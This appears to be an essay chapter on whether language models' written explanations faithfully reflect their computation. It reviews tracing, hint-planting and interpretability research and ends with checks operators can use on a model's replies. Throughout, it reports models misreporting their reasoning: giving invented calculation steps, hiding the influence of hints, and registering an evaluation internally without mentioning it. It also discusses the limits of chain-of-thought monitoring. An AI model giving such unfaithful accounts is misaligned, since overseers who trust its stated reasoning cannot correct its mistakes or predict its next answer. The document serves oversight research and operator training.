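Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the best-known example. The researchers traced which parts of a small model's internal activity contributed to its answer when they asked the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to add 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the nearest number that fits is 95.

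When asked how it reached 95, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing sums.

Nothing in the reply would make an operator suspicious, because 95 is correct and the school method does produce it. But someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, while a model that combines an estimate with a last digit may go wrong in other ways. An operator who believed the description would misunderstand how the model adds and might later look for the wrong kind of mistake.

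The same research found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in one model. When the model computed the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the step it wrote down. For the cosine of a large number, it reported doing a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. In a third case, the prompt suggested that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4, and the model worked backwards, inventing a value of 0.8 for the cosine because that would lead to 4.

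The tracing method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, so a missing trace is not quite proof that no calculation took place. Researchers also needed a few hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, so operators could not use the method during a mission.

### What a faithful explanation has to get right

An explanation can be faithful without listing every internal calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify the important causes and how they led to the answer. Its example is a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. The model writes that the third side is 13 and that the perimeter is therefore 30.

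Each step in a model's explanation should matter, so that changing it could change the answer. The answer should also depend on the stated steps. If someone adds the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" to the prompt, and the model copies 32 without mentioning the line, the written steps were not the real reason for its answer. The explanation should also include every major cause of the answer. Barez and colleagues add that the reasoning should be sound, though they call this optional in one place and necessary in another. Soundness seems optional, since an accurate account of bad reasoning would include the bad reasoning.

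Operators can catch some failures by reading the model's reasoning. For example, a model may write that the third side is 16, then use 13 in the next step and get the right perimeter. Reading won't reveal a shortcut like the one for 36 + 59, because it leaves no such inconsistency in the text.

Barez and colleagues think part of the problem is that these models process information along many paths at once, while text presents one step after another. Several paths may also lead to the same answer. In one test, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and it still answered 12. Much of the evidence for this account comes from small models, so it may not apply equally to the largest ones.

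Developers often overlook the problem. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and found that 21.7% treated a model's written reasoning as a true account of its computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did. An organisation that buys a system described as "explainable" should therefore ask whether anyone has tested its explanations.

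### Planting a hint

Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside a model by planting a cause and seeing whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it:

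acknowledgement rate = hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all hint-driven answers

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes six types of hint, including an expert's supposed opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before, and an answer said to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. When hints influenced them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so operators shouldn't treat detail as a sign of accuracy.

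Planted hints are artificial, and Barez and colleagues cite research suggesting that tests using them can overstate unfaithfulness. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without hints. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

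### More hints acknowledged, but seldom in the final answer

Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight models. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

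It is hard to tell how much of this is progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its earlier result, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. The result also depends heavily on the scoring method. When hints quoted an expert's opinion, 53.9% of responses counted as acknowledging the hint if the reasoning had to rely on it, but 97.3% of the same responses counted if certain keywords were enough. A faithfulness score in a product brochure means little unless the vendor explains how it was measured.

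Under the stricter method, models were least likely to acknowledge the hints that most resemble ordinary conversation. They acknowledged the hint 35.5% of the time when the prompt mentioned the model's supposed earlier answer, compared with 79.4% when it gave an answer obtained without authorisation. So if an operator writes "The site manager thinks the room is clear. Do you agree?", the model may agree because of the manager's opinion but cite only the scan.

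This complicates the advice to name the expected alternative in a "why" question, because doing so reveals what the operator thinks. A sensible compromise is to get the model's recommendation before expressing any opinion, then ask the contrastive question.

The difference between the reasoning and the final answer may be the result that matters most to operators. In a rougher keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only about 28.6% of their final answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the most faithful reasoning, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that the models were prompted to select one answer, and short answers naturally leave things out. Nobody asked the models "why" afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have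 replied. Still, an operator who sees only the final answer could easily miss an influence that the model openly acknowledges in its reasoning. Training should show operators where to find the reasoning, if the interface displays it.

### Does an explanation help predict the next answer?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. It argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will handle a similar case. If a model's explanation for diagnosing heart disease is the patient's age, an observer can expect a different answer for a younger patient who is otherwise the same.

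They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. Five other language models predicted each model's second answer, with and without its explanation of the first. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

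gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some useful information.

Some of that information did not depend on the model's access to its own workings. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the observers still got 88% to 95% of the benefit. The remainder suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, but most of the value seems to come from a sensible account of how someone might decide such a case.

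Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning all five observers who read them made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounded reasonable, and only the second case showed that the model didn't apply it consistently.

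These observers were language models, not people. Human operators might learn less from an explanation, or their knowledge of the job might help them reject a bad one.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Written reasoning is probably most informative when a model needs it to solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research supporting this, along with a finding that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) offers some reassurance about easier problems. It tested eleven models with hints in the form of puzzles. Unless told to conceal their reasoning, the models tended to write it out even when they could have decoded the hint without doing so.

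As models improve, they need to write out less of their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers expect this to make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. They found that better initial training makes a model better at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that some later training can make it better at controlling what its reasoning reveals.

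Anthropic has seen the same trend. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved from trying to fully explain their mechanisms towards safety work with nearer-term benefits.

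Some of that work translates internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One takes a snapshot of a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and describes it in words. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must have preserved. Researchers used this tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested but had not mentioned it. They confirmed such findings by independent methods.

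That confirmation matters because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful or readable descriptions. Lindsey writes that as models do more reasoning without writing it down, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect their internal activity directly, which suggests the existing tools still need work.

Other researchers are developing tools to detect unfaithful reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put a model's computation into words at each step of its reasoning and trained a classifier to recognise where the computation and the reasoning diverge. In an experiment described in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), simple detectors of a model's internal activity, applied before it had written anything, predicted its use of hints as well as a language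 model that read the full reasoning did.

All these tools need access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. A developer could build the tools into a product to show warnings, but for now most operators have to check replies without that access.

### When an unfaithful explanation still helps

An operator who asks "why" may want to know what caused the model's answer or whether there are good reasons to accept it. The explanation's faithfulness matters for the first purpose, but much less for the second. Anyone can confirm that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, however the model produced it. Similarly, the explanation "The camera never showed the corner behind the second boiler" is useful if the video confirms it, even if the model made its recommendation for some other reason.

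Barez and colleagues likewise recommend keeping written reasoning for communication and monitoring. They consider reasoning that omits a shortcut incomplete rather than false, and therefore useful once someone has validated it. They consider reasoning that hides the influence of a hint actively misleading.

The people assessing loan applications had no records to check the AI's reasons against, and they relied on it too much. Even reasons that can be checked can be one-sided. A model that reached an answer for a bad reason may list three true facts that support the answer and leave out the fact that counts against it. An operator should therefore look for evidence against the answer as well as check the evidence offered for it.

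Faithfulness matters again when the operator wants to predict what the model will do next or fix the cause of a mistake. If a model recommends the right building because the operator seemed to favour it, checking the stated reasons will confirm the recommendation but won't reveal that the next recommendation may also follow the operator's opinion.

### Teaching operators to check the reply

Training should teach operators to treat a model's account of its reasoning as a claim, like a statement from a witness who may be mistaken. They can then ask for something they can check against evidence the model didn't produce.

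Suppose a search coordinator writes to a language model, "I assume we'll start with the east wing. Here are the reports of missing people. Where should we search first?" The model recommends the east wing because more people are missing there.

| What to ask for | How to check it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Open them | One of the four reports cited for the east wing is about the west wing |
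| Intermediate results | Recalculate them | The model counted four people in the east and three in the west, but the correct count is the reverse |
| A prediction for a changed input | Make the change and run the case again | Without the coordinator's opening remark, the model recommends the west wing |

The first two checks show that the recommendation is wrong, which is all the coordinator needs to know in an emergency. The third suggests why, but only if the coordinator runs the case again in a new conversation, because asking "Would you have said the same without my remark?" just produces another claim. Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the coordinator should run the case several times with the remark and several times without it before concluding that the remark changed the answer. With a physical robot, this kind of test belongs in a simulator or a review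 after the mission.

Operators have to use the material they request to check the system's claims. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people never clicked on any of the sources they were given. Automatic logs can make checking quicker when an AI agent takes actions as well as writing text. If a coding agent reports that it ran a set of tests, an operator can check whether it did in a log kept by separate software. Such a log provides part of what MYCIN's record did, since it shows what the agent did but not why.

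None of the faithfulness experiments described here tested whether operators can learn to make these checks. The French school workshop came closest. It taught pupils to judge a chatbot's answers, but it measured whether they asked follow-up questions, not whether they verified the replies. So the case for this training rests on what researchers know about the models rather than on results from trained operators.

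Trainers could use the planted-hint experiments as an exercise. They could add a misleading remark to some practice cases, so that the model gives a wrong answer with plausible reasons, and have trainees find out what influenced it. Other cases should contain remarks that don't change the model's answer. Otherwise, trainees may learn to reject any answer that agrees with something in the prompt, even when it is correct.
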